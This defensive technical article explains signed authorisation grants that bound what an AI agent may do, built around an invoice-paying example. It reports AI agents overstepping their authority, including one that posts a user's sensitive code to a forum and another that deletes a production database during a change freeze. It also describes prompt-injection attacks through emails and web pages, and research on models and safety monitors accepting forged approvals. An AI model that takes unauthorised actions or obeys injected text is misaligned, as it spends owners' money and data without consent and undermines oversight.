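# Cryptographically signed authorisation grants for AI agents, and why a model cannot raise its own permissions

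## Who decides what an AI agent may do

An AI agent is software in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as reading email, running code or buying things. It has two parts, the model and the client. The model is a neural network that reads and produces text. The client is an ordinary program that runs the model, holds the tools and passwords, and carries out or blocks the actions the model proposes. The agent's owner is the person or organisation whose money, files and accounts it uses. The client sends requests to services, such as a bank or a mail provider.

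Today, passwords, settings, pop-up questions and instructions to the model usually determine together what an AI agent may do. An alternative is to use one document, called a grant, that states what the agent may do, within what limits and until when. The owner signs the grant with a cryptographic key, and the client checks the signature and the limits before each action. The model never holds the key, so nothing it writes or reads can widen the grant. This approach builds on digital signatures and the study of programs that misuse their permissions, both of which are decades old and predate language models.

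### From proposal to action

A small company might let an agent pay its invoices. The owner allows the agent to pay only three named suppliers, up to 500 euros per invoice and 2,000 euros in total, until Friday at 18:00.

On Wednesday one of the three suppliers emails an invoice for 430 euros. The client passes the text of the email to the model, along with a list of the available tools, one of which makes bank transfers. The model cannot make the transfer itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "The model never runs anything on its own." The model instead writes a short structured request in the format described in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. The request contains an identifier for the call, the name of the tool and the input, which here is a payee and an amount. The client reads these values and runs the code that contacts the bank. It then adds the bank's reply to the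 conversation so that the model can continue with the next invoice.

The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside services, follows the same order. In its *Tools* (2026), the model selects a tool, the client sends the call, and the server (the program that offers the tool) returns the result to the client. Every such request exists only as text before the tool runs, so that is the natural time to check it.

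Anthropic runs web search, web fetching and code execution on its own servers. The deploying company's client can switch these tools on or off in advance, but it cannot inspect each call and usually learns of a call only after it has finished. The company's client executes most other tools itself, normally including payment tools.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

A bank that receives a transfer order must establish who is asking (authentication) and what they may do (authorisation). Web services often use different error codes for failures of each. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) specifies error 401 for a request with an expired or invalid credential, and error 403 for a request whose credential is valid but does not grant the permission needed.

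Authentication is of limited help with agents, because the invoice agent logs in with the same company credentials whether it is paying a real bill or a fraudulent one. In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a working draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues propose that services require proof that the particular request is authorised, instead of checking who sent it. A component called the verifier makes the decision, and the organisation that owns the resources has to be able to trust it.

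The credential in Jones and Hardt's rules is a bearer token, a string of characters that works for whoever holds it, without proof that they possess a cryptographic key. OAuth is the standard behind many of the screens that ask a user to let one app into another account. The account owner approves the access, an authorisation server issues a token to the client app, and the app attaches the token to its requests. Bearer tokens are simple to check, but a copy left in a log file works as well as the original. Requests made with a stolen token "appear legitimate" to the service, according to the security rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026). Short lifetimes limit the damage. Jones and Hardt's sample token expires after an hour.

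A credential can also do harm without being stolen. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates source code into something a machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, which destroyed the billing records. Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own and the user's, and no way to specify which one to use for a given write. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone gave the compiler the extra permission. Hardy proposed using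 capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have made the compiler write to it.

A model with tools is in the compiler's position, and it is easier to mislead. Prompt injection is text placed in what a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring model to approve the application. Programmers can close a similar weakness in databases with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never treats a user's input as a command. David C sees no equivalent for language models. A model receives instructions and data as one run of text, with no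 built-in boundary between them, and predicts what comes next. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends putting the main protection outside it, in ordinary code that limits what the system can do.

On Thursday the invoice agent receives another email that looks like a normal invoice, except for a sentence saying that the company's payment limit is now 10,000 euros. The model reads this sentence alongside the company's real instructions. It may ignore the sentence, or it may propose a transfer of 9,800 euros. If the transfer goes through, the company loses the same amount whether the model obeyed a command or believed a false statement.

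Criminals already send emails of roughly this kind. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that the company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The emails carried fake invoices for around 88,000 dollars and instructions for email agents that were hidden from human readers. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a similar tactic on websites, where the security company Zscaler found hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

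Models also make mistakes with money when nobody hides anything. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, gave 12 models 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers. Nine of the models fell for a seller's trap at least once, and most of these failures involved repeat charges or quotes above the list price. Three models passed 79 of the 80 tasks, which is a good record, but a fraudster can keep sending invoices until one is paid.

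David C cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule would prevent the invoice agent from doing its job, which is to read mail from outsiders and then spend the company's money. The company needs limits on the agent that hold whatever the mail contains.

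### Where permission lives today

Many agents get their access from an API key, a secret string that identifies an account to a service. The Model Context Protocol makes its authorisation procedure optional, and clients that connect to a server program on the same machine are supposed to take credentials from the environment, the settings a program receives from the operating system when it starts. Some services issue keys with narrow permissions, but few let a customer limit payments to three particular suppliers until Friday. A key that allows a payment of 430 euros often allows one of 10,000 too. Companies used to contain this risk by having one person approve an invoice and another pay it. An agent with access to email, procurement and payments can undo that division. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) describes this danger as collapsing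 decades of financial controls into one identity.

Settings files are more precise. A client can read a list of allowed tools, folders or amounts from a file and refuse everything else. Because ordinary code does the refusing, the model cannot get past the list through persuasion. A commentary from the Agentic AI Foundation favours limiting an agent's workspace in this way, through server configuration and the inputs that tools accept. But a plain file carries no proof of who wrote it. Whoever can edit the file can change the limit, and many agents have a tool for editing files.

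Confirmation dialogs return the decision to the owner. The Model Context Protocol's text on tools recommends that a human always be able to deny a call and that applications show confirmation prompts. It uses "SHOULD", which in technical standards marks a recommendation, rather than "MUST", which marks a requirement. A client can therefore follow the standard without ever asking for confirmation, and some clients have a mode that does this. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on limits for agent software, cites an incident record in which an agent clearing a project cache removed an entire drive while running without a confirmation step.

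Where the dialogs do appear, people tire of them. In Bucci and colleagues' account, the owner considers each request at first, then clicks OK without much thought, and finally grants broad permissions to stop the interruptions. This account is plausible, and the behaviour is familiar from cookie banners, but it is not a measurement.

The last common place to set a limit is the prompt, with a sentence such as "never pay more than 500 euros". This is easy to add and often works, since models generally try to follow their instructions, but nothing stops the model when it doesn't. In July 2025, according to an incident record that *Bounded Loops* also cites, an agent deleted a production database (the live one, with real data) during a freeze on changes. The agent had been told not to touch production and had acknowledged the instruction, but nothing in the software that executed its actions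 enforced the freeze.

For the invoice company, then, the 500-euro limit is either missing from the code that could enforce it or written somewhere that others may be able to change. It would help to record the limit in a form that lets the client tell who wrote it.

### What a signature adds

A digital signature does this. The owner's software generates two keys, which are large numbers with a mathematical link between them. The owner keeps the private key secret and may give the public key to anyone. To sign a document, the software computes a short digest of it, called a hash, and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature, a string of bits. To check the signature, another program takes the document, the signature and the public key and returns a yes or a no:

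- signature = Sign(private key, document)
- Verify(public key, document, signature) = yes or no

The signature check passes only if the signature came from the matching private key and the document is exactly the one the owner signed. If someone changes 500 to 10,000 in the document after signing, the check fails.

Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government standard, anyone can verify a signature with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can generate one. In elliptic-curve schemes, one of the families the standard approves, the private key is a secret number, and the public key is the point reached by adding a fixed point on a curve to itself that many times. Software can compute the public key in a fraction of a second, but working back from it to the private key is meant to be impractical. Reading the public key therefore does not help the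 model forge a grant, as long as the agent cannot replace that key with a different one.

All of this depends on the private key staying secret, as NIST stresses. Bucci and colleagues doubt that a model can protect a secret from a cleverer version of the prompt "Tell me your private key". The owner therefore keeps the key on a device that the agent cannot use.

The invoice company can now put its terms into a grant and sign it. Thursday's email may still convince the model that the owner has raised the limit, but the model saying so isn't evidence that the owner agreed. The client compares the proposed 9,800 euros with the signed limit of 500 and refuses. To raise the limit, the company has to sign a new grant.

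The owner signs the grant. The client checks each proposed action against it. The model only proposes.

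## Why a model's word cannot count as permission

Suppose the invoice company had no signed grant. Thursday's email says the payment limit is now 10,000 euros. The client has no other way to check whether the owner approved the change, so it asks the model.

The model's answer depends on the stranger's email as well as the owner's instructions. The model might write "the owner approved this" because the owner did approve it or because a sentence in the email led it to, and the client can't tell which from the words. The statement is evidence of approval only if the model is more likely to make it when the owner has approved than when they haven't, and the stranger can keep rewording the email until the model makes it either way. Asking the model to check again doesn't help much, because it rereads the same email. A client that accepts the model's answer as permission therefore lets whoever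 wrote the email use the owner's authority.

*SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents, uses the term "approval and authority spoofing" for cases where someone fabricates or implies an approval and the agent treats it as a legitimate reason to act.

*The Follow-Up Effect* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily models accept unverified claims. The researchers wrote 130 requests, such as refunds and insurance claims, that written criteria clearly deny because one required item is missing. Each model received a fact sheet marked as verified and a customer's note marked as unverified. In one case, Claude Haiku 5.5 denied an insurance claim for lack of proof of purchase. The customer replied that a receipt was attached. Nothing was attached, but the model approved the claim because "the customer has now supplied a store receipt." The same model denied a fresh copy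 of the claim that included the identical message. In seven of the eight setups in this part of the study, models approved between 14% and 95% of requests after a follow-up with a made-up fact.

Forged authority was less effective. A note from an invented supervisor clearly raised approvals in only one of nine setups, where Seed-2.0-Mini with reasoning on approved 42.1% of the requests. GPT-6.1-Sol, the one frontier model in the study, approved nothing it should have denied. So some models are hard to fool, at least with fixed messages of this kind.

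Approvals can also change when one model summarises earlier work and another reads the summary, as happens in many agents. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) had eleven models act as safety monitors and showed them 40 risky actions, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard, each with a note that the action was authorised. When the note was labelled "unverified", the approval rate was 5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 9% for Qwen2.5-14B. Without the label, the rates rose to 60% and 98%. Several other monitors approved most of the actions even with the label.

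Hu then passed labelled notes through ordinary memory-compression steps, in which a model shortens text for storage. Between 36% and 90% of the notes lost the label's meaning, depending on the model, with no attacker involved. A current frontier model might read more carefully than Hu's monitors, most of which were small open models, but it could not recover a warning that an earlier step had deleted. A signed grant is safer here because a paraphrase of it fails the signature check.

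### The same mistake without an attacker

A client that accepts a model's word as permission can make an unauthorised payment even when nobody lies. Suppose a regular supplier sends a genuine invoice for 620 euros. The limit is 500 euros, the owner is on a flight, and the supplier will stop deliveries on Friday if it isn't paid. A model trained to complete tasks may conclude that the owner would obviously agree, and report the payment as approved. The model may be right, but the owner hasn't agreed, and a client that counts the model's guess as approval no longer enforces the 500-euro limit.

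Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested how often agents overstep when nothing stops them. They collected 44 real cases and expanded them into 286 tasks, each pairing a user's instruction with a list of actions that the instruction does not authorise. In one, the user asks the agent to find the cause of a programming error and to consult a forum. The agent posts the user's sensitive code on the forum from the user's account, then reports the correct fix.

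The researchers ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three client programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. They deliberately left the unauthorised actions technically possible. Agents took at least one in 19.2% of runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.1% at high effort, 19.3% at low). Agents that consulted the user before finishing took unauthorised actions less often, in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not.

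Zhang and colleagues also built 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the source of the pressure on the agent. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs when the pressure came from a planted malicious instruction, and in 23.5% when it came from an ordinary, harmless source. This may be because developers have worked harder to guard against malicious instructions than against excessive helpfulness.

The paper concludes that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. That seems too strong, since the researchers built the tasks around known failures and an agent probably exceeds its authority less often in everyday work. However, they counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others.

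*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes similar behaviour in programming, where an agent can finish the stated task and still do damage through reasonable-looking steps that the user never approved. This behaviour proved difficult to measure. If the prompt stated the permitted scope, the agent only had to match its actions against the text, and the test no longer showed whether it could work out the boundary itself. Many real instructions, such as a request to tidy up a folder, leave the boundary unstated.

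An agent may make an unauthorised request without anyone claiming authority. In one experiment in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026), agents without the required approval made the unauthorised request in all 60 cases where a message claimed authority and in all 60 where it didn't. The claim had no measurable effect because the failure rate was already 100% without it.

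### What the client can guarantee

A client can offer much firmer assurance if it never consults the model about permission. Let G be the set of grants that the owner has signed, and let R be the client's own records, such as the time and the amount already spent. The client then allows exactly these actions:

- Allowed(G, R) = all actions *a* such that some grant in G covers *a*, given R

The model's output is not part of this definition. It determines which action the model proposes but does not affect whether that action is in the set. The central guarantee of signed grants is therefore that a model without the owner's private key can choose among the allowed actions but cannot add to them unless it forges a signature.

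The guarantee rests on four premises:

- Neither the model nor any tool it can use has access to the private key.
- The client checks every action before carrying it out, and the agent has no other way to act.
- The agent cannot change the stored public key, the client's records or the code that does the checking.
- The owner's signing software never signs something merely because the model says it should.

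The client carries out an action only if it finds a grant that covers the action and has a signature matching the stored public key. The agent cannot replace that key, so it is the owner's. The signature must therefore have been produced with the owner's private key or forged. The model cannot use the private key, and the owner's software does not sign on the model's word alone. So unless the signature was forged, the owner decided to sign a grant that covers the action. The same reasoning applies to each later action, so a model gains nothing by making a thousand proposals instead of one. How hard forgery is depends on the signature scheme, and modern schemes aim to make it infeasible.

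The model affects the records indirectly, because each payment it proposes adds to the amount spent. Normally this only uses up the grant, but a careless design could break the guarantee. For example, if refunds reduced the recorded total and the agent could trigger them, it might pay out far more than 2,000 euros overall. The client's rules for updating its records therefore need as much care as the signature check.

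The proof doesn't assume that the model is honest or competent, and it holds even if a stranger fully controls what the model writes. But it doesn't guarantee that the model will choose well. Bucci, Caballero and Karp point out in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* that a crafted input can redirect an agent without violating any access control, because the agent has permission for the action it takes.

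When the rule against signing on the model's say-so fails in practice, the cause is usually a false premise. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes one such case. A browser agent works inside the user's signed-in session, so it can press an approval button meant for the user. Text on a web page led agents to approve access that the user's task did not mention, and the service received what looked like the user's own decision. In the paper's example, a check at the point where the service receives the approval rejected the request. An owner's signature would also have prevented this if it came from a separate device that the agent could not operate.

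### When a right can leak

Long before language models, computer scientists asked whether a program could end up with permissions that nobody meant to give it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, represented permissions as a table. Each row stands for a user or program, each column for a file or other resource, and each cell lists the rights that user or program has over that resource. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes rows and columns. For example, one command might let a file's owner add "read" to a colleague's cell for that file.

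A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that did not contain it before. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that whether a given right can leak is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can determine this correctly for every starting table and set of commands.

Their proof uses the table to imitate a Turing machine, a simple abstract model of a computer. The cells record the contents of the machine's tape, and the commands carry out its steps, adding new rows and columns when it needs more tape. One final command leaks the right if the machine stops. An algorithm that could always detect leaks could therefore also tell whether any given program will eventually stop, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do. The result depends on commands flexible enough to imitate a computer. If each command may make only a single change to the table, an algorithm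 for detecting leaks does exist.

*A Linear Time Algorithm for Deciding Subject Security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) studies a much simpler system, the take-grant model. The model represents users and programs as points, and their rights as labelled arrows between the points. The two special rights are "take" and "grant". If Ann has the take right over Ben, she can acquire any right he holds. If she has the grant right over him, she can give him any right she holds. Users can also create new points and give up rights.

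When every point is an active user or program, Ann can obtain a right over a resource if somebody already holds that right and a chain of take and grant arrows, each pointing in either direction, connects her to the holder. Without such a chain, she can never get a right she does not already hold. A computer can check this in time proportional to the size of the drawing. The result assumes that everyone along the chain cooperates, which is a sensible assumption about a model that may follow a stranger's instructions.

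In this picture, a client that accepts the model's claims about approvals in effect draws a take arrow from the model to the owner. Strangers who can steer the model can then reach the owner's rights too. The client avoids adding this arrow if it accepts only signed grants.

The undecidability result is compatible with the guarantee above. It rules out any single method that works for every possible system, but a particular system with simple rules can still have an easy proof. With signed grants, only the owner's signature adds permissions, and the model cannot produce that signature. The result is better read as a warning to designers who let tools and sub-agents invent their own rules for creating and passing on rights, because such a system could become as hard to analyse as an arbitrary program.

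Hardy's capabilities, the references that carry their own permission, follow a related rule that a program can receive authority only from someone who already holds it. Bucci and colleagues write that delegates "cannot pass more than they hold." The invoice agent's model does not hold the right to raise the payment limit, so it cannot give anyone that right by stating that the limit is higher. This holds even when the statement matches the information the model has.

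### Teaching the model to judge authority

Developers also try to solve the problem by training the model to rank instructions by their source, in what is called an instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, puts its own fundamental rules first, followed by OpenAI's system messages, then instructions from the application's developer, then the user's instructions, and finally default guidelines that context can override. Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have "No Authority" unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some.

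Under these rules, Thursday's email is information and cannot change the payment limit. The *Model Spec* also covers the 620-euro invoice, because an agent must stay within the scope agreed with the user, even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's best interest. Only the original user or developer can approve a wider scope. If the source of an instruction is unclear, the model should ask before doing anything costly. OpenAI suggests recording the allowed tools, the maximum cost and the latest time in a structured form that the platform can enforce, which would provide most of a grant except the signature.

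*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) describes what Anthropic wants from its models. It calls those whose instructions a model should give weight to "principals". These are Anthropic, the companies that build on its platform, and their users. The document generally favours good judgement over strict rules, but says rules make most sense when errors would be serious enough to make predictability critical, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. Payment limits seem to meet both conditions.

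OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Askell and Carlsmith warn that Claude's behaviour might not always match the ideals in its constitution.

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) measured how far models follow the hierarchy. It tested 32 model configurations, five times each, on 2,688 scenarios. In some, a user contradicts the system's instructions. In others, an instruction hidden in a tool result, such as an email or web page, contradicts what the user wanted. On average, models followed the higher-ranking instruction 84.6% of the time when the user contradicted the system and 69.6% of the time when a tool result contradicted the user. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%.

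The scenarios closest to the invoice agent's situation test whether a tool result can change the details of an action, such as its target. Models resisted this 76.7% of the time on average. Average resistance to tool results rose from 63.4% without a warning in the prompt to 76.2% with a detailed one.

Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every hidden instruction in the tool results, which shows that a high average failure rate is not inevitable. But when a user pushed against the system's rules on which tools it could call, it followed those rules only 81.6% of the time. GPT 5.4 followed the same kind of rule every time but obeyed a few instructions in tool results. A company could pick the model that does best on the conflicts it expects, but it would have to repeat the comparison with each new model.

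A model can get this wrong in several ways. According to *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), it can overlook or misstate an instruction, rank the instructions wrongly, or rank them correctly and then act against its own conclusion. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) finds that a model can internally give too much weight to the lower-ranking request.

*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) tentatively explains why some models rely too much on tool results. During training, a search result or a program's output is usually more reliable than the user or the model's own memory, so the model learns to rely on it. If this is right, it is hard for the invoice agent's model to rely on the bank's reply about the account balance but ignore an email about the payment limit, because both arrive as text from a tool and look like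 statements of fact.

Another idea is to give the model something to check, such as a password. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (Sam, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes 500 scenarios in which the prompt contains a secret and a password, and the model should reveal the secret only to users who give the password. GPT-4o never revealed it to users without the password, but it responded correctly to only 83.4% of users who gave it. Gemini-2.5-Flash also withheld the secret every time from users who simply asked, but only 40.4% of the time when users added a standard text designed to talk models out of their rules. Some models wrote the password in their visible reasoning. All twelve models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. Still, a few lines of ordinary code can compare two passwords without these errors, and Sam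 and colleagues recommend moving the check outside the model.

*Signed-Prompt* (2024) proposed an early version of signed permission. A program called an encoder replaces the commands in the owner's instructions with signed versions, and the developers adjust the model so that it acts only on those. A stranger's email would contain only ordinary commands, which the model should ignore. But the signed versions are natural-language text that the model has to recognise, so they are closer to passwords than to the digital signatures described earlier. A stranger who learned the signed form of a command could presumably write it in an email, and the decision to act would still depend on how the model read the text.

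A real digital signature in the prompt would be harder to fake but harder for the model to check. Verification takes exact arithmetic on very long numbers, which a model that predicts text does poorly. The model could call a program to do the arithmetic. If the client acts directly on the program's result, the check takes place outside the model, and the prompt no longer needs the signature. If the client acts on the model's report of the result, an email stating that the signature has already passed may be enough to get a payment through.

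### Fewer errors and smaller errors

Supporters of better training can fairly reply that models are improving, and that GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes on some of these tests. Perhaps models will soon judge authority better than most employees do.

However, a model with a perfect test score can still make errors. GPT-6.1-Sol approved none of the follow-up claims in 108 cases, but according to Yao and colleagues, its true approval rate could be as high as 2.7% at the 95% confidence level. A fraudster can also make many attempts. If each email independently had a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of a hundred would succeed is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and a fraudster who learns from each failure could do better.

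Making the model more cautious can also make it reject safe actions. In Hu's experiment, the "unverified" label made Llama-3.1-8B more cautious about risky actions but cut its approval of safe ones from 70% to 40%. A client that checks a signed grant can refuse the 9,800-euro transfer without becoming more likely to reject a normal invoice.

Bucci and colleagues argue that efforts to keep an AI from trying to do something bad can only be "probabilistically successful", while withholding a permission works even if the AI tries. Their example is an agent that can check a bank balance but has no permission to spend the money. Training makes a model's errors less frequent, and an outside check limits the damage from those that still happen. A single mistake could otherwise cost the invoice company everything in the account, but the grant lets the agent pay out at most 2,000 euros by Friday, and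 only to three suppliers the company already knows. Within those limits, the company still relies on the model, for example to notice that a supplier has sent the same invoice twice.

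## What a signed grant contains and how it is signed

A grant is useful only if ordinary code can apply it without interpreting it. The invoice company's owner therefore writes the terms as a structured document. In JSON, a common text format that pairs names with values, it might look like this:

```
{
  "id": "grant-0417",
  "issuer": "company-key-2",
  "agent": "invoice-agent-key-1",
  "action": "bank.transfer",
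  "payees": ["ACCT-1180", "ACCT-2257", "ACCT-3094"],
  "currency": "EUR",
  "max_each_cents": 50000,
  "max_total_cents": 200000,
  "valid_from": "2026-11-30T08:00:00Z",
  "valid_until": "2026-12-04T17:00:00Z",
  "signature": "mR4x..."
}
```

The grant expires on Friday at 18:00 in the company's time zone, which is 17:00 UTC. The signature, shortened here, covers all the other fields.

### What each field prevents

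The client uses the issuer field to choose the key for checking the signature. This is a pinned key, meaning the owner's public key, stored in advance where the agent cannot change it. If the client accepted whatever key arrived with the grant, anyone could fool it by generating a key pair, writing a grant for a million euros and signing it.

The agent field limits who can use the grant. If the company also runs an agent that answers customers' questions, that agent should not be able to use a payment grant it finds in a shared folder. The field identifies a key belonging to the agent's client, so a bank can demand proof that the program presenting the grant has the matching private key. This is called holder binding, and it makes a stolen copy useless without that private key. The client's key is separate from the owner's key and cannot sign grants.

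The action "bank.transfer" permits only transfers, so the agent cannot apply for a loan even if the bank's software offers one. The grant identifies payees by account number because names are easy to imitate and a common fraud is an email falsely claiming that a supplier has changed banks. The currency field stops the agent from paying 500 pounds under a limit meant for euros.

The limit per invoice alone would let 9,800 euros leave the account in twenty payments of 490. The total limit stops this after the fourth payment. The client keeps the running total in its own records, because the grant's contents are fixed once the owner signs.

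The end date limits the damage from a forgotten grant. The start date lets the owner sign next week's grant today without making it usable yet. Both are in universal time, since "Friday at 18:00" is a different moment in Lisbon than in Helsinki.

A grant's identifier lets the client tell a new grant from a replay, in which someone presents an old copy again. If the first 2,000 euros run out and the owner signs a second grant on the same terms, the two documents would be identical without an identifier. The owner can also use the identifier to specify which grant to cancel.

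One signature covers the whole document. If the owner signed each field separately, someone could combine the payees from one grant with a higher limit from another, and every signature would still be valid.

### The Delegation Receipt Protocol

*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) describes a much fuller format, in which a grant is called a "delegation receipt". The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. It is an individual submission that the IETF has not endorsed, and it expires on 15 December 2026. Nelson's company, Authproof, has a commercial interest in the format because it runs a hosted service that implements the protocol.

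The scope of a receipt has two lists, one of allowed actions and one of denied actions. Each entry names an operation and a resource. The client refuses anything on neither list, and a denial overrides a permission. An owner can use the denied list to make exceptions, for example to let an agent read every mail folder except the one for payroll.

Nelson bans natural language from the scope fields. A model would have to interpret a phrase such as "reasonable office expenses", and a stranger's email could influence that interpretation. A program can check an entry such as "bank.transfer" just by comparing two strings.

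The entries have no place for an amount, however, so the 500-euro limit has to go into an optional field. The draft includes one for a more detailed, machine-readable scope, which seems the natural choice. Using the general-purpose metadata field would be dangerous, because verifiers must ignore metadata they do not recognise. A client that did not recognise the limit's name would skip it and allow the 9,800-euro transfer, and the grant's signature would still be valid. A client should refuse any grant containing a limit it cannot interpret.

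A receipt must also list at least one "boundary", a prohibition that holds regardless of the operator's later instructions to the agent. By default, the boundaries should block writing, deleting and running programs on any resource that the allowed list does not name. But the draft's pseudocode refuses every action that matches a prohibition, even on resources that the allowed list names. A client that followed the pseudocode literally, and counted a transfer as a form of writing, would block the company's legitimate payments. This mistake would give the agent no extra permissions, but it would stop the agent from doing its job.

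Nelson is mainly concerned about the operator, the company that builds and runs the agent, which is often not the owner. Suppose the invoice company rents its agent from a software vendor. The owner reads the vendor's instructions to the model, finds them sensible and signs. A month later the vendor rewrites them to pay certain suppliers early. To catch this, the receipt includes a hash of the instructions, made with the standard SHA-256 method. Before each action, the client hashes the current instructions and does not act if the result differs from the hash in the receipt.

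Under this test, a vendor needs a new signature even to correct a spelling mistake. The test works only if the verifier receives the same instructions as the model. A dishonest vendor that runs the client itself could send the old text to the verifier and the new text to the model.

The draft fixes the order of signing:

1. The operator shows the owner the instructions, the proposed scope, the boundaries and the validity period.
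2. The owner reviews them.
3. The owner signs.
4. The signed receipt goes to an append-only log, a record that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.
5. The log returns a timestamp and a proof that it has recorded the receipt.
6. The agent may begin.

This order prevents an operator from letting the agent act first and obtaining the receipt afterwards. The log's timestamp counts as the time of issue, so nobody can backdate a receipt by changing a computer's clock. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, which exposes any later insertion or deletion in the middle of the log. Someone could still cut off the end of the log or show different versions to different people. Nelson acknowledges this in the June version of the draft and recommends independent monitoring. The same passage in the May version does not include this warning.

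Two other designs rely on a document that the owner's key signs. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a protocol for agents that make payments on blockchains. The owner signs a certificate that lists the agent's key, its general capabilities, the largest single payment for each currency, and the dates. A separate policy sets the total limits and the permitted recipients, and the certificate contains that policy's hash. The software that holds the signing keys accepts a policy only if it matches the hash, so the owner's signature protects the policy as well. This keeps the certificate short, but checking a payment against the total limit requires both documents.

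*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a riskier system, BAID. A module inside the agent drafts a credential listing a task, a scope and a validity period, checks the owner's face or fingerprint, and then signs with the owner's private key. The check establishes that the owner is present, but none of the three steps in the workflow has the owner read the terms. A manipulated agent might draft a scope that is too wide and have it signed within seconds. The invoice company's separate signing device should display the terms before it signs.

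### Why both sides need identical bytes

A signature covers a sequence of bytes, and there are many ways to write the same grant as bytes. One program might put the currency before the action, and another might add a space after every colon. The grant would mean the same thing, but its hash would change and the signature check would fail. The owner's software and the client therefore have to serialise the grant (turn it into bytes) in exactly the same way.

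Nelson gives six rules for this. Programs sort the names alphabetically at every level, remove unnecessary spaces, encode the text in UTF-8, keep lists in their original order and write each number in its shortest form. They also use one standard form for characters that have several, such as "é", which a computer can store as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. Under these rules, {"b":1,"a":2} and {"a":2,"b":1} produce the same bytes. Storing amounts as whole numbers of cents avoids another cause of differing bytes, because programs may write 500 euros as 500, 500.0 or 5e2.

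A mismatch of this kind makes the client refuse a good grant, which is annoying but harmless. It is more serious when two programs find different terms in the same bytes. Consider a grant that contains this line:

```
{"max_each_cents": 50000, "max_each_cents": 1000000}
```

When a name appears twice in a JSON document, some programs keep the first value and others keep the last. The owner's device might therefore display a limit of 500 euros, while the client later reads 10,000. The signature would still be valid because the bytes never changed. An attacker could exploit this if the owner's software let the agent draft the grant. Having both programs reject any document with a repeated name prevents this. Nelson's six rules don't cover repeated names, but the draft recommends following the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which excludes them.

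Another way to avoid disagreements is to send the exact bytes that the owner signed, so that the client need not rebuild them. A delegation receipt carries a copy of these bytes alongside the readable fields, which creates a new risk that the two could differ. In the draft's full pseudocode, the client checks the signature on the copy, then reads the permitted actions from the readable fields without comparing the two. If someone widened the permissions in the readable fields and left the copy alone, the signature would pass and the client would apply the wider terms. A shorter version of the procedure, elsewhere in the draft, avoids this fault by rebuilding the bytes from the readable fields. In general, a client can avoid it by taking its terms only from bytes whose signature it has checked.

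### What it means that nobody can forge a signature

The guarantee that a model cannot widen its own permissions holds "unless the signature was forged", so it matters what cryptographers mean by forgery. The usual definition comes from Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Ronald Rivest, who published it in the 1980s. It describes a game against an attacker:

- The attacker receives the public key.
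- The attacker chooses documents m₁, m₂, …, m_q and receives a valid signature on each. The choice of each document may depend on the signatures so far.
- The attacker then produces a document m* and a signature s*.
- The attacker wins if Verify(public key, m*, s*) = yes and m* is not one of the documents m₁, …, m_q.

A signature scheme is existentially unforgeable under chosen-message attack if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of forging a signature on a new document, even after obtaining signatures on other documents of its choice. "Existentially" means that a forgery on any new document counts, even a meaningless one.

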